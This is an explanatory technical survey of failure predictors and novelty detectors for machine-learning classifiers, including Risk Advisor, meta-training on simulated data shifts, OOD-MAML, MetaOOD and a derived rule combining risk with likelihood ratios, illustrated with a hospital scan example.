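### Risk Advisor: separating noise from lack of data

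*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) presents Risk Advisor, a failure predictor for base models whose internals are inaccessible. It needs only the base model's training data and the model's predictions on that data. Risk Advisor consists of ten predictors, each made of many small decision trees trained in sequence on random parts of the data. Each predictor *m* outputs a probability of error, *gₘ*(*x*), and *ḡ*(*x*) is the average of these ten probabilities.

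Whether the ten predictors agree helps to explain why an input is risky. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. It is 1 when *p* is 0.5, and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Risk Advisor computes three quantities from it:

- total uncertainty = *H*(*ḡ*)
- noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) = average of *H*(*gₘ*)
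- lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) = total uncertainty − noise

Suppose all ten predictors give the blurred scan a probability of 0.5. The total is 1, the noise is 1, and the lack of data is 0. On the scan from the unfamiliar scanner, five predictors give 0.1 and five give 0.9. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1, but each predictor's probability is far from 0.5, so the noise is only 0.47 and the lack of data is 0.53. More scans of the same kind won't make the blurred one readable, so a radiologist should review it. For the new scanner, the hospital can collect scans and retrain the base model. Lahoti and colleagues also treat a high *ḡ* as a sign of a third problem, a base model too simple for its task, because such a model makes systematic errors that are easy to predict.

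They add everything up into one risk score:

risk score = *ḡ* + noise + lack of data = *ḡ* + *H*(*ḡ*)

With the paper's equal weights, the noise and lack-of-data terms add up to the total uncertainty, so the score depends only on *ḡ* and the split between the two terms has no effect on which inputs the system rejects. Oddly, the score rises until *ḡ* reaches 2/3 and then falls, because entropy falls as failure becomes more certain. An input that is certain to fail scores 1.0, which is lower than the 1.5 for an input with an even chance of failure and about the same as the score for one with a 23% chance.

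The formula comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the right answer *Y* can be when the probability of error is *p* and there are *K* classes:

*H*(*Y*) ≤ *H*(*p*) + *p* log₂(*K* − 1)

With three classes, log₂(*K* − 1) is 1 and the right-hand side equals the risk score. But uncertainty about the right answer is different from the chance that the base model is wrong. With two classes, for example, if the base model is certain to be wrong, the right answer must be the other class, so no uncertainty remains. Ranking inputs by *ḡ* would be safer for rejection alone. The difference is probably small in practice, since few inputs should have a *ḡ* above 2/3 when the base model is reasonably accurate.

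Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on four changes of data, each with four types of base model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four model types. The first two columns of figures are for ranking failures, and the last is for telling new inputs from familiar ones.

| Training data → new data | Failures: base model's confidence | Failures: risk score | New inputs: lack of data |
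|---|---|---|---|
| White wine → red wine | 0.57–0.72 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.81–0.91 |
| US heart patients → patients from four countries | 0.68–0.76 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Men's census records → men's and women's | 0.69–0.85 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.48–0.57 |
| White law students → white and Black students | 0.70–0.76 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.68–0.72 |

The risk score ranked failures better than the base model's own confidence in all but one of these sixteen comparisons. The exception was a random forest on the heart patients, where the risk score got 0.72 and the model's confidence got 0.75.

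The lack-of-data score was much less consistent. It did very well on wine, with an AUROC of 0.87 for spotting the unfamiliar red wines. One neural network's own confidence had an AUROC of only 0.25 there, because the network was usually more confident on the red wines than on the white ones. On the heart patients, another neural network's confidence did better than the score, at 0.63 against 0.54. On the census records, the score's AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although Lahoti and colleagues write that it was always better than guessing. Women's records may look too much like men's for the ten predictors to disagree about them. The risk score still ranked failures on those records well.

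Lack of data may be a better guide to what data to collect next. Lahoti and colleagues used it to choose additional heart patients from a reserve set to train on. Adding 20% of the reserve raised the base model's accuracy on the new patients from about 0.6 to 0.9. With the other ways of choosing, accuracy levelled off at around 0.7, even with 40% of the reserve.

### Better prediction, worse selection

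A higher AUROC doesn't ensure fewer errors among the accepted answers. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested failure predictors on street scenes that a segmentation model had divided into regions such as road or car. They counted a region as a failure if it overlapped no real region of the same class, so a badly outlined car did not count.

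The two predictors were a logistic regression on each region's size, shape, class and probabilities, and the paper's adaptation of MetaSeg, an earlier method that uses somewhat different measurements. For one segmentation model on 200 images, MetaSeg had the higher AUROC, 0.8420 against 0.8375. But when each predictor kept the 90% of regions it rated safest in every image, 24.709% of the kept regions were failures with MetaSeg, against 24.464% with the logistic regression. These differences are small, and the reversal may be partly chance. The order can reverse because AUROC compares regions across all images, while the failure rate among kept regions depends only on which 10% are removed from each image.

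The choice of baseline also matters. MetaSeg kept fewer failures than a ranking by the entropy of the logistic regression's forecast in all twelve comparisons, but Kang and colleagues did not establish an advantage over ranking by the forecast probability itself. Entropy is a weak baseline for the same reason it distorts the risk score. A region with a 95% chance of failure has an entropy of 0.29 and one with a 50% chance has an entropy of 1, so a ranking by entropy rejects the second region first.

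### Rare errors

A base model that is 95% accurate makes only 50 errors on 1,000 examples. A failure predictor can match that 95% accuracy by never predicting a failure, and ordinary training does little to steer it away from doing so.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich's remedy is to give errors more weight in the loss. If each error counts *w* times as much as a right answer, the predictor learns odds of failure that are *w* times too high. With *w* = 19, a true risk of 5% comes out as 50%. The order of the inputs stays the same, but anyone who wants to apply Chow's rule has to convert the output *q* back:

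*g* = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*))

Chen's training set, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, distorts the probabilities in the same way. Reweighting also adds no new errors, so if the hospital has only three examples of some type of mistake, the predictor still has only three to learn from.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, produce more errors by damaging the images on purpose. Their base model reads road signs. To imitate fog, they mix each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

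*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only haze is left. They also blur the images, and combining five levels of haze with five levels of blur turns 100 photographs into 25 sets of 100. They measure the base model's accuracy on each set and use it to give the set a safety level. For example, the level might be "normal operation" above 90% accuracy and "emergency stop" below 20%. The monitor then learns to recognize the level from a single image.

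This supplies plenty of bad conditions to learn from, but each label describes a whole set of images rather than a single answer. If the base model gets 85 of the 100 images in a set right, all 100 have the same label. The monitor therefore learns how dangerous the conditions are, but can't separate the 15 errors from the 85 right answers. It also learns only the kinds of damage its designers thought to simulate. Meta-training also addresses the shortage of errors.

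### Errors on held-out data

The shortage of errors is worst on the base model's own training set. Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model made only 127 errors there, and those tended to be outliers. A failure predictor trained on the same images would learn to treat almost every input as safe, and its few examples of failure would bear little resemblance to the base model's mistakes on new images.

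Most of the failures therefore have to come from data the base model has not seen. Bahat and Shakhnarovich train their predictor on one part of the validation set, which base models don't train on, and test it on the other. Labelled examples used this way can't also improve the base model. A hospital with few labelled scans could instead train five copies of the base model, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and record each copy's errors on the remaining fifth. Every scan then gets a correctness label, though the labels describe the copies' predictions and not those of the model in use.

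Lahoti and colleagues train Risk Advisor on the base model's own training data. That can work for a simple model, such as a logistic regression that makes systematic mistakes on its training data, but it looks riskier for a large network that has fitted nearly every example. ConfidNet also learns from the training set, but the TCP at least distinguishes answers that are right by a wide margin from those that are barely right.

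The same problem recurs if a third model is trained on the failure predictor's scores, because those scores are too good on the examples the predictor was trained on. Kang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the images at both stages, so that each score in the third model's training data comes from a predictor that wasn't trained on that image.

### When the base model changes

Correctness labels apply to only one version of the base model. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on more scans with scars, and the model now classifies them correctly. The old failure predictor still scores them at 0.6, so every scar scan becomes a false rejection. The new version may also make new mistakes that weren't in the predictor's training data.

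The effect of retraining the model depends on which inputs the predictor uses. Retraining can change what each internal feature responds to, so the predictions of a predictor that uses those features may become meaningless. A predictor that uses only the raw input will still predict the old model's failures. Chen claims that SceneRejector can be used with any classifier for the same task and classes. This is plausible because SceneRejector compares the objects an answer was based on with a list that people made. But Chen trained a separate rejector for each type of room and each kind of bias, and didn't test the claim.

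The simplest fix is to run the new base model on the held-out data, record new labels and retrain the predictor. This takes little work as long as the held-out data are kept out of the base model's training set. But the scans the old model got wrong are also the most useful for improving it, and once the hospital adds them to the training set, it can no longer use them to find where the new model fails.

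### What resembling a past failure means

Each input is a point in the space of whatever features the failure predictor sees, and the base model's past errors and past right answers are two clouds of points. If the base model's error rate is π, and *p*₀(*x*) and *p*₁(*x*) are the densities of the errors and the right answers around *x*, the ideal score is:

*g*(*x*) = π *p*₀(*x*) / (π *p*₀(*x*) + (1 − π) *p*₁(*x*))

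So a scan's score should depend on the share of errors among nearby past cases, not just on how close it is to past errors. A scan near 12 errors and 8 right answers should score 0.6, while one near 12 errors and 800 right answers should score about 0.015. The formula also leaves out how familiar the scan is. *CANDOR* (2026), which examines how medical images relate to their neighbours in feature space, makes the related point that an image discordant with its neighbours can be in-distribution and still get a confident prediction.

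A model's errors usually fall into several clusters. In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) describe each image by attributes that a person can check, such as visible properties. They cluster the base model's mistakes and learn a separate function for each cluster. Each function uses only a few attributes, so they can print the results as a "specification sheet" that lists when a user should ignore the system.

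Far from both clouds, the two densities are close to zero and the data hardly constrain the score. It then depends on the form of the predictor. Suppose the hospital's predictor is a logistic regression with three features: blur, scar and a noise pattern that comes only from the new scanner. The noise pattern was 0 in every past scan, so the predictor had no reason to give it any weight:

log-odds of failure = −4 + 4 × blur + 4.4 × scar + 0 × noise pattern

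An ordinary scan with a scar gets log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance of failure. A sharp scan from the new scanner with no scar gets log-odds of −4, or about 2%, however strong the noise pattern is. The predictor rates it as one of the safest scans of the day, though no past scan supports that rating. A decision tree has a similar weakness, because it gives a distant point the same failure score as the training data its rules group it with. Since most past answers were right, that score is often low.

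One response is to train the predictor on other kinds of failure too. *FailSAE* (2026), a failure predictor for models that combine images and text, replaces the two correctness labels with four: correct, wrong on a familiar image, wrong on an out-of-distribution image, and wrong on an image an attacker has altered. But the training data can include only kinds of failure that someone has already collected.

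Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured how much such examples can help. They tested an STL-10 classifier on an equal mix of STL-10 photographs and photographs of house numbers, and their predictor had to detect every wrong answer. When trained only on STL-10 photographs, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.825, barely better than the 0.818 of the maximum softmax probability. Adding CIFAR-100 photographs, which contain no house numbers, to its training raised the AUROC to 0.898.

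## Meta-training on simulated changes of data

At every step of training, Qu and colleagues train the failure predictor on one group of data and check whether what it learned also works on a group that looks different. A hospital could form these groups from scans it already has, which helps because it can't collect the base model's errors on scans from a scanner it hasn't bought yet.

Meta-training on simulated changes of data is meant to fix two weaknesses of failure predictors: they have few errors to learn from, and they perform poorly on inputs from a new source. It treats both as one problem, in which the predictor learns patterns that hold only in its particular mix of training data.

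### One round of training

Let φ stand for all the parameters of the failure predictor. The base model stays fixed. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Build a virtual training set and a virtual testing set out of the training data, and make them differ on purpose. Call the predictor's loss on the virtual training set *A* and its loss on the virtual testing set *B*.
2. Take a trial gradient step on the virtual training set: φ′ = φ − α∇*A*(φ).
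3. Measure the loss of the trial parameters on the virtual testing set, *B*(φ′).
4. Go back to φ and make the real update, using both losses:

φ ← φ − β∇[*A*(φ) + *B*(φ − α∇*A*(φ))]

Here α is the size of the trial step and β the size of the real one. Training uses the trial parameters φ′ only to compute *B*, then discards them. Because the trial step never uses the virtual testing set, *B*(φ′) is low only if what the predictor learns from one set also works on the other. After training, the predictor needs no trial steps and no labels from the new source.

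### What the second-order term does

The update takes the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient, so it involves second derivatives. By the chain rule, the gradient of *B*(φ′) with respect to φ is

(*I* − α*H*) ∇*B*(φ′)

where *I* is the identity matrix and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *A*. The α*H* part is there because a change in φ also changes the direction of the trial step.

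Qu, Li and colleagues, in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation (Supplementary)*, use a first-order approximation to show what this achieves:

*B*(φ′) ≈ *B*(φ) − α ∇*A*(φ) · ∇*B*(φ)

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the virtual testing set, and the second rewards gradients that point in the same direction.

Suppose the hospital's predictor has one weight on blur and one on a text label that a single ward prints on its scans. On the virtual training set, the gradient is (−2, −1), so raising either weight lowers the loss. On the virtual testing set, it is (−2, 3), so raising the blur weight still lowers the loss but raising the label weight increases it. With α = 0.1, the trial step raises the weights by 0.2 and 0.1. The blur change lowers the testing loss by about 0.4 and the label change raises it by about 0.3, so the loss falls by only about 0.1 overall.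 The real update moves φ towards settings where the two gradients conflict less. However, it responds only to disagreement between the sets, so it does not discourage the predictor from using a misleading clue that works equally well on both.

### Making the two sets differ

Qu and colleagues randomly split the training set into two halves at the start of each pass through the data. Odd-numbered rounds use one half and vary how often the base model is right, while even-numbered rounds use the other half and vary what the images look like.

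For the odd-numbered rounds, 60% of the half goes into a pool for virtual training sets and 40% into a pool for virtual testing sets. The virtual training set is a random batch from its pool. For the virtual testing set, the method draws a random percentage between 0 and 100 and chooses examples so that the base model is right on about that share of them. A predictor that does well on the virtual training set by labeling nearly every input safe will have a large testing loss in a round where the base model is right only 15% of the time.

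This reuses the recorded errors without adding new ones. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, 99.8% of the correctness labels for training were 1, meaning the prediction was correct. If that share holds for whole images, a training set of 10,000 images would contain 20 errors, and about four of them would be in the pool for virtual testing sets. Every error-heavy batch would have to draw its errors from those four until the next pass reshuffles the data.

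On average, half the examples in these virtual testing sets are errors, so a predictor trained this way with cross-entropy will tend to overstate the risk of error, as it does when errors get extra weight in the loss. Qu and colleagues measure how well the predictor ranks answers, which doesn't reveal this problem.

It is harder to vary what the images look like, because all of them come from one dataset. The failure predictor is itself a convolutional network, and each of its layers produces a stack of maps, called channels, that record where in the image a pattern occurs. For each channel *c* of a map with height *h* and width *w*, the method computes the mean and standard deviation over all positions:

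μ_c = (1/*hw*) Σ *v*

σ_c = √((1/*hw*) Σ (*v* − μ_c)²)

Here *v* is the channel's value at one position. These statistics ignore where things are in the image and mostly reflect its style, such as contrast or graininess. The method joins the statistics of all layers into one vector per image and sorts the vectors into six clusters with *k*-means, which groups nearby points. One cluster supplies the virtual training sets for the whole pass, and each even-numbered round takes its virtual testing set from one of the other five. In the hospital, one cluster might hold dark, grainy scans from a portable machine and another bright, sharp ones.

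### The 2022 results

Qu and colleagues added this training to three existing failure predictors. SLURP uses an image and its depth map to predict errors in the estimated depths, and counts a pixel as correct if its estimated depth is within 25% of the true depth. The other two, ConfidNet and a predictor trained with Steep Slope Loss, predict errors by image classifiers. Steep Slope Loss is designed to separate the scores of right and wrong answers.

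| Test data | Predictor | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, trained on KITTI | SLURP | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Cityscapes, trained on KITTI | SLURP | 0.400 | 0.601 |
| Cityscapes, after fine-tuning on Cityscapes | SLURP | 0.849 | 0.933 |
| The same, heaviest fog | SLURP | 0.801 | 0.938 |
| The same, heaviest rain | SLURP | 0.857 | 0.909 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ConfidNet | 0.9882 | 0.9891 |
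| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 0.9212 | 0.9226 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | Steep Slope Loss | 0.7368 | 0.7860 |

The gains on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, are very large after fine-tuning. The usual remedies did much worse. Repeating the errors more often in training while also blending pairs of images gave 0.869 in clear weather. Weighting errors more heavily in the loss gave at most 0.861 across five choices of weight.

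The fog result is weaker evidence about hard conditions than it looks, because thicker fog did not make failures harder to rank for either SLURP or its meta-trained version. From the lightest fog to the heaviest, SLURP's AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.801, and the meta-trained version's rose from 0.934 to 0.938.

The row for a predictor trained only on KITTI matters most for a hospital with a new scanner, and its results are the weakest. SLURP's 0.400 is worse than guessing, meaning it tended to rate wrong pixels as safer than right ones. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.600, almost the same as the 0.601 from meta-training. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse it, so the improvement is real, but 0.601 is still too close to guessing to rely on.

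The method barely changed the results on small images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, the share of errors that were also accepted fell from 3.33% to 2.22% on MNIST. The published rates for the MNIST base model are all multiples of 1/90, so it apparently made 90 errors, and the improvement is one image. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 44.94% to 44.69%, which is about two images if the base model made 700 to 800 errors. The full method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.9226, compared with 0.9222 for Steep Slope Loss without meta-training.

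The ImageNet results are harder to judge. AUROC rose by almost five points, which is substantial, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the improved predictor still accepted 76.70% of the errors, down from 80.48%. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which depends on how many of the flagged answers are wrong, rose only from 10.26% to 10.33%.

### What the trial step adds

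Some of the improvement could come just from showing the predictor more varied batches. To check this, Qu and colleagues built the virtual sets the same way but dropped the trial step and trained the predictor on *A*(φ) + *B*(φ), which they call joint training. In a second test, they kept the trial step but filled both sets at random, so the sets no longer differed on purpose. The figures are AUROC on Cityscapes.

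| Training | Clear | Heaviest fog | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLURP alone | 0.849 | 0.801 | 0.857 |
| Trial step, random sets | 0.852 | 0.803 | 0.859 |
| Differing sets, joint training | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.869 |
| Differing sets and trial step | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

In clear weather, differing sets alone add 0.018 and the trial step alone adds 0.003, but the two together add 0.084. The theory predicts this, because if both sets come from the same mix of data, their gradients mostly agree already and rewarding agreement has little effect.

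The size of the effect is surprising, though. Joint training and the full method differ only by the trial step, and α was 0.0005 in the depth experiments. The reward for aligned gradients therefore has a weight of only 0.0005 in the loss, yet it accounts for the whole rise from 0.867 to 0.933. That could happen if the gradients are large or the loss has high curvature. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how stable the gain is.

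The other choices had less effect. Varying only the share of right answers gave 0.908 in clear weather, and varying only the style of the images gave 0.900. Using two clusters gave 0.911, and using four, six or eight clusters gave between 0.931 and 0.933.

There appears to be no independent replication of the depth results. The public code covers MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the method brought almost no improvement. *Towards More Reliable Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Foo and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to semantic segmentation and changes the update so that training ends in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. All four of its authors also worked on the 2022 paper, so it is not an independent check of the method.

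### Simulated changes and real ones

Qu and colleagues argue that their virtual testing sets only need to differ from the virtual training set, because any difference penalizes knowledge specific to that training set. The testing sets don't have to resemble the data a predictor will receive later. If that is right, a hospital could train a predictor this way without guessing what its next scanner will be like.

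The argument has a gap, because the virtual sets can differ only in ways that the training data already vary. In the earlier logistic regression example, one feature is a noise pattern that comes only from the new scanner. The loss gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its feature, and this feature was 0 in every past scan. The gradient for its weight is therefore 0 on every virtual set, however the hospital clusters its scans, so meta-training never changes that weight. A deep network shares features between inputs and may do better, but the training procedure does not ensure that it will.

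The experiments suggest that clustering one dataset by style prepares a predictor for changes in style, but it may do much less for a new source, where the camera, the places and the base model's typical mistakes all change together. The fog and rain are computer-generated effects laid over Cityscapes photographs, and the predictor had already been fine-tuned on Cityscapes with labels, so only the weather was new. The move from KITTI to Cityscapes is the only depth estimation test where the images come from a different source, and there the AUROC was 0.601.

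Another option is to choose the changes by hand. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor to recognize failures from how activations change from layer to layer. Training starts with the base model's natural errors on validation data and later adds rotated, shifted and noisy inputs, which cause more systematic failures. Like joint training, this exposes the monitor to more kinds of failure, but it has no trial step to check whether what the monitor learns from one kind also applies to another.

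*A Canary in the Neural Mine* does without simulated changes and chooses every setting of its failure predictor on familiar data alone. It supplements the maximum softmax probability with a measure of how typical an input's features are for the predicted class, computed from the part of the features that the main patterns in the training data don't explain. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of the maximum softmax probability in 379 of 385 combinations of model and shift, and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. The largest gains came on natural shifts such as ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. These results show that a predictor can improve on real shifts without using simulated ones, but they don't show that this approach beats meta-training, because the comparison is with the standard baseline.

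If the hospital already has a batch of unlabelled scans from the new scanner, it can test more directly whether the base model is reliable on them. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron, a test for harmful covariate shift. Detectron trains classifiers to agree with the base model on familiar data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. If they can disagree much more on the new batch than on a fresh batch of familiar data, the base model's answers on the new batch are poorly supported. The 2025 version, meta-detectron, generates these classifiers with a model meta-trained on the weights of other classifiers. Its test data include Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with real shifts between hospitals. But the result applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which scans to decline.

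### Learning to spot novelty from five examples

Meta-training can also produce novelty detectors. *OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) considers a detector that gets only five examples of each familiar class and no unfamiliar ones. It builds on MAML, which searches for starting parameters from which one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples produce a good classifier.

Each training task has five images of a single class, all labelled 1. If the classifier adapts to those alone, it learns to answer 1 to everything. Jeong and Kim therefore give it a few fake images labelled 0, and meta-training learns the pixels of the fakes along with the classifier's starting parameters. Within each task, the method proceeds as follows:

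1. The classifier takes a gradient step on the five real images and the fakes.
2. Every pixel of the fakes moves in the direction that makes the adapted classifier do worse on them. The fakes become harder to tell from the real class.
3. The classifier adapts again, using the original fakes and the harder ones.
4. The method tests the result on 25 images of the class and 25 images of other classes, and uses the loss to update the starting parameters, the starting fakes and the distance the fakes move.

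In use, the system applies five of these detectors to a task with five familiar classes. If every detector scores an image below the threshold, the system rejects it. Otherwise, the system assigns the image to the class with the highest score. The number of classes can therefore change without retraining.

Moving the fakes tightens the boundary around the familiar class. In one case, a sunflower detector using only the starting fakes gave a picture of a motorcycle a 0.987 probability of being a sunflower. With the harder fakes, the probability fell to 0.267. One reviewer in NeurIPS's *OOD-MAML* reviews (2020) found this experiment a bit anecdotal because it covers a single example.

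Jeong and Kim set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images on tasks from meta-training, then tested it on 1,000 tasks with new classes. Half the test images were familiar, so detection accuracy is the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images rejected. The last column is calculated from the two published figures. These results were obtained with three fakes.

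| Dataset | Detection accuracy | Unfamiliar images rejected | Familiar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 97.1% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 67.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% |
| miniImageNet (larger photographs) | 62.1% | 67.7% | 56.4% |

The threshold worked on handwritten characters, but on miniImageNet it accepted 56% of familiar images instead of 95%. At that rate, a hospital would send almost half of its routine scans to a radiologist. The threshold failed to transfer to new classes even though the detector had been trained on many tasks of the same form, with photographs from the same collection.

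This also affects the comparison with other methods. On miniImageNet, OOD-MAML rejected 68% of unfamiliar images, while ODIN, an earlier detector running on a MAML classifier, rejected only 12%. But ODIN accepted about 90% of familiar images. In detection accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake, OOD-MAML scored 62% and the other methods scored between 50% and 55% at the same target. The gain is modest, since guessing scores 50%. A NeurIPS reviewer had worried about this kind of unfairness, because the submitted version used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for OOD-MAML and a 95% target for the other methods. Jeong and Kim then adopted the same target for all of them, which satisfied the reviewer, but the acceptance rates on the test tasks still ended up far apart.

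OOD-MAML also assumes that images of known classes keep their usual appearance. *TrustLoRA* (2025) points out that models struggle to separate known classes from unseen ones when covariate shift has changed how the known classes look.

*MADOD* (2024) meta-trains for this situation. Its tasks use data from several domains that share the same classes, such as photographs and drawings of the same animals, and each task treats some known classes as unfamiliar. The inner step trains the classifier with an extra loss term that encourages it to give the same answer across domains. The outer step then uses separate examples to evaluate its classification and its energy score, a novelty score computed from all of its raw class scores. Since the tasks leave some classes out, a last round of training fits the final layer to all the known classes. Unlike OOD-MAML, the finished detector doesn't adapt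 to the new domain, so the hospital would need labelled scans from several older scanners but none from the new one.

### Choosing a detector from its record

MetaOOD picks one of eleven existing detectors by their record on earlier datasets, without changing the detectors themselves. Qin and colleagues' results show why the choice matters. When the familiar data were photographs of clothing, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against every unfamiliar set. Its AUROC fell to 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, when the familiar data were ImageNet and the unfamiliar images showed particular breeds of bird and models of car and aircraft. The nearest-neighbour score also did very well on clothing and badly on ImageNet. Averaging the scores of all eleven detectors did significantly worse than MetaOOD's choices.

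Always using the same detector, however, works nearly as well as MetaOOD. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a language model, descriptions of the datasets and detectors and asked it to choose a detector without seeing any past results. It consistently picked OpenMax, which measures how far an input's class scores lie from the centre of each class. This choice ranked among the top three of the twelve selection methods. MetaOOD's advantage over it was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but a hospital that always used OpenMax would often have done well.

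MetaOOD also needs a description of the unfamiliar data, and its regression relied on that description about as heavily as on the description of the familiar data. The hospital can describe the images from a scanner it is about to install, but not a disease that nobody has thought of or a fault that hasn't occurred yet, and those are the cases in which it most needs a novelty detector. The current version always recommends something, but Qin and colleagues would like a future one to output "I do not know" when no earlier dataset is relevant.

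MetaOOD also ranks detectors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs, but a rejector should be judged by how well it catches the base model's errors. The same procedure could rank detectors by how well they caught errors on earlier datasets. The hospital would then have to describe the base model too, because the same scans can be easy for one model and hard for another.

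## Combining the two scores into one rejection rule

A hospital that uses both a failure predictor and a novelty score gets two numbers for each scan and must turn them into one decision. The rejector can decline a scan if either number is high, or it can use a formula to add the numbers and compare the total with a single threshold. It can also feed both numbers into another model that learns from examples when to decline.

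### Declining if either score is high

An either-or rule, which rejects a scan if either score exceeds its threshold, takes the least work. The scores can have different units because the rule doesn't add them. The rejector can also report which threshold a scan exceeded, so the hospital knows whether the scan is unusual or of a kind the model is known to get wrong. Kang and Lo's bug finder works roughly this way, since its novelty detector can override the classifier.

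Using both thresholds can increase false rejections, though. If each threshold alone would reject 5% of familiar scans, the two together reject between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if the scores are independent.

The either-or rule also accepts scans that are both moderately risky and moderately unfamiliar. A hospital that tolerates a 20% risk of error would want an answer on an ordinary-looking scan with a 15% risk. It might not want an answer if the scan also looked slightly unfamiliar, but the rule accepts the scan in either case. Lowering both thresholds would reject the unfamiliar scan, but also the ordinary one. To separate them, the rejector needs to specify how much lower the risk must be to offset a given increase in novelty.

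### Deriving the best rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, and Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived this exchange rate. Both analyses assume that a share *q* of the incoming inputs are outliers, meaning that they come from an out-of-distribution source and that any answer to them is wrong. The derivation uses these quantities:

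- *p*_in(*x*) and *p*_out(*x*) are the probability densities of input *x* under the training source and the outlier source.
- Λ(*x*) = *p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*) is the likelihood ratio.
- ρ(*x*) is the conditional risk of *x*, assuming that it comes from the training source.
- *c* is the loss for declining a familiar input, *m* the loss for answering an outlier, and *d* the loss for declining an outlier.

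Each input is either familiar or an outlier, so each possible decision has two contributions to its expected loss:

answering: (1 − *q*) *p*_in(*x*) ρ(*x*) + *q* *p*_out(*x*) *m*

declining: (1 − *q*) *p*_in(*x*) *c* + *q* *p*_out(*x*) *d*

The system should decline when the loss from answering is larger. Moving the outlier terms to one side and dividing by (1 − *q*) *p*_in(*x*) gives the rule:

decline if ρ(*x*) + (*m* − *d*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) × Λ(*x*) > *c*

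So the best score is the conditional risk plus a constant times the likelihood ratio. No other rule can have a lower average loss, because this one makes the choice with the lower expected loss for every input. It works for any fixed base model, including one the hospital bought, as long as ρ is that model's risk.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 for declining a familiar input, 1 for answering an outlier, and 0 for declining an outlier, and 10% of inputs are outliers. The constant that multiplies the ratio is then 1 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. An input with a risk of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.8 scores 0.15 + 0.111 × 0.8 = 0.239. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the system declines the input, though neither term alone would exceed the threshold. An input with a risk of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.5 scores 0.106, so the system answers it.

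Calculating the expected losses directly confirms the first decision. With a ratio of 0.8, the input has about an 8% chance of being an outlier, so the expected loss is 0.92 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.22, for answering and 0.92 × 0.2, or about 0.18, for declining.

Narasimhan and colleagues describe the same rule as a confidence threshold that depends on the input. In this example, the system declines an input if its risk is above 0.2 − 0.111Λ. This limit is 0.2 when the ratio Λ is 0 and falls to 0.111 when Λ is 0.8. When Λ is above 1.8, the limit is negative, so the system declines however confident the base model is. If there are no outliers, the ratio term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

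No confidence threshold can replace the ratio, because softmax divides all the probability among the diagnoses on its list. If a scan fits two of them equally well and fits no others, softmax gives each 0.5, whether the patient has a 1% or a 90% chance of having a disease that isn't on the list.

### What sets the constant

The constant depends on how much worse it is to answer an outlier than to decline it, and on the odds that an input is an outlier. The odds can matter a lot. With the same losses as before and a threshold of 0.2, the two inputs from the example score as follows:

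| Share of outliers | Constant | Risk 0.15, ratio 0.8 | Risk 0.05, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.158, answer | 0.055, answer |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.239, decline | 0.106, answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.950, decline | 0.550, decline |

A hospital rarely knows this share, and it can jump on the day a new scanner arrives.

Declining an outlier also carries a loss, since a radiologist still has to read the scan. If that loss is also 0.2, the constant falls to 0.8 × 0.111 = 0.089 and the first input scores 0.221, still above the threshold. With these losses, the formula is Chow's rule applied to the whole stream, which declines an input when the total chance of a wrong answer is above 0.2, counting every answer to an outlier as wrong.

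Covariate shift changes the constant much more, because the base model may read many scans from an unfamiliar scanner correctly. If it gets 30% of them wrong, the average loss from answering one is 0.3 and the constant is only (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.111 = 0.011. If it gets 10% wrong, the constant is negative, and looking unfamiliar becomes a reason to answer. Franc and colleagues rule out a negative constant by assuming that answering an outlier always has a higher expected loss than declining it. A hospital that treats every unfamiliar scan as a certain error will set the constant far too high.

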